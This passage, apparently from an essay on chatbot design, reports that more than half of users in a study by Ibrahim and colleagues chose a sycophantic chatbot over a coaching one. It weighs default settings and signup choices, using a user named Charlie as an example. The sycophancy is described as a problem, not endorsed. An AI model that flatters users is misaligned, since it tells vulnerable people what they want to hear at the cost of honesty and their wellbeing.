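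But the people who most need a coach may be the least likely to choose one. When Ibrahim and colleagues let people pick between chatbots, more than half chose the sycophantic one. Most users also keep the settings they are given, so the company decides for them when it sets the default. It could ask people to choose a role when they sign up, before they are upset about anything, and ask again every few months. Charlie might well choose the coach while he is calm. That choice may not protect him for long if he can switch the coach off when he is upset months later, but locking the setting would take the decision away from him.
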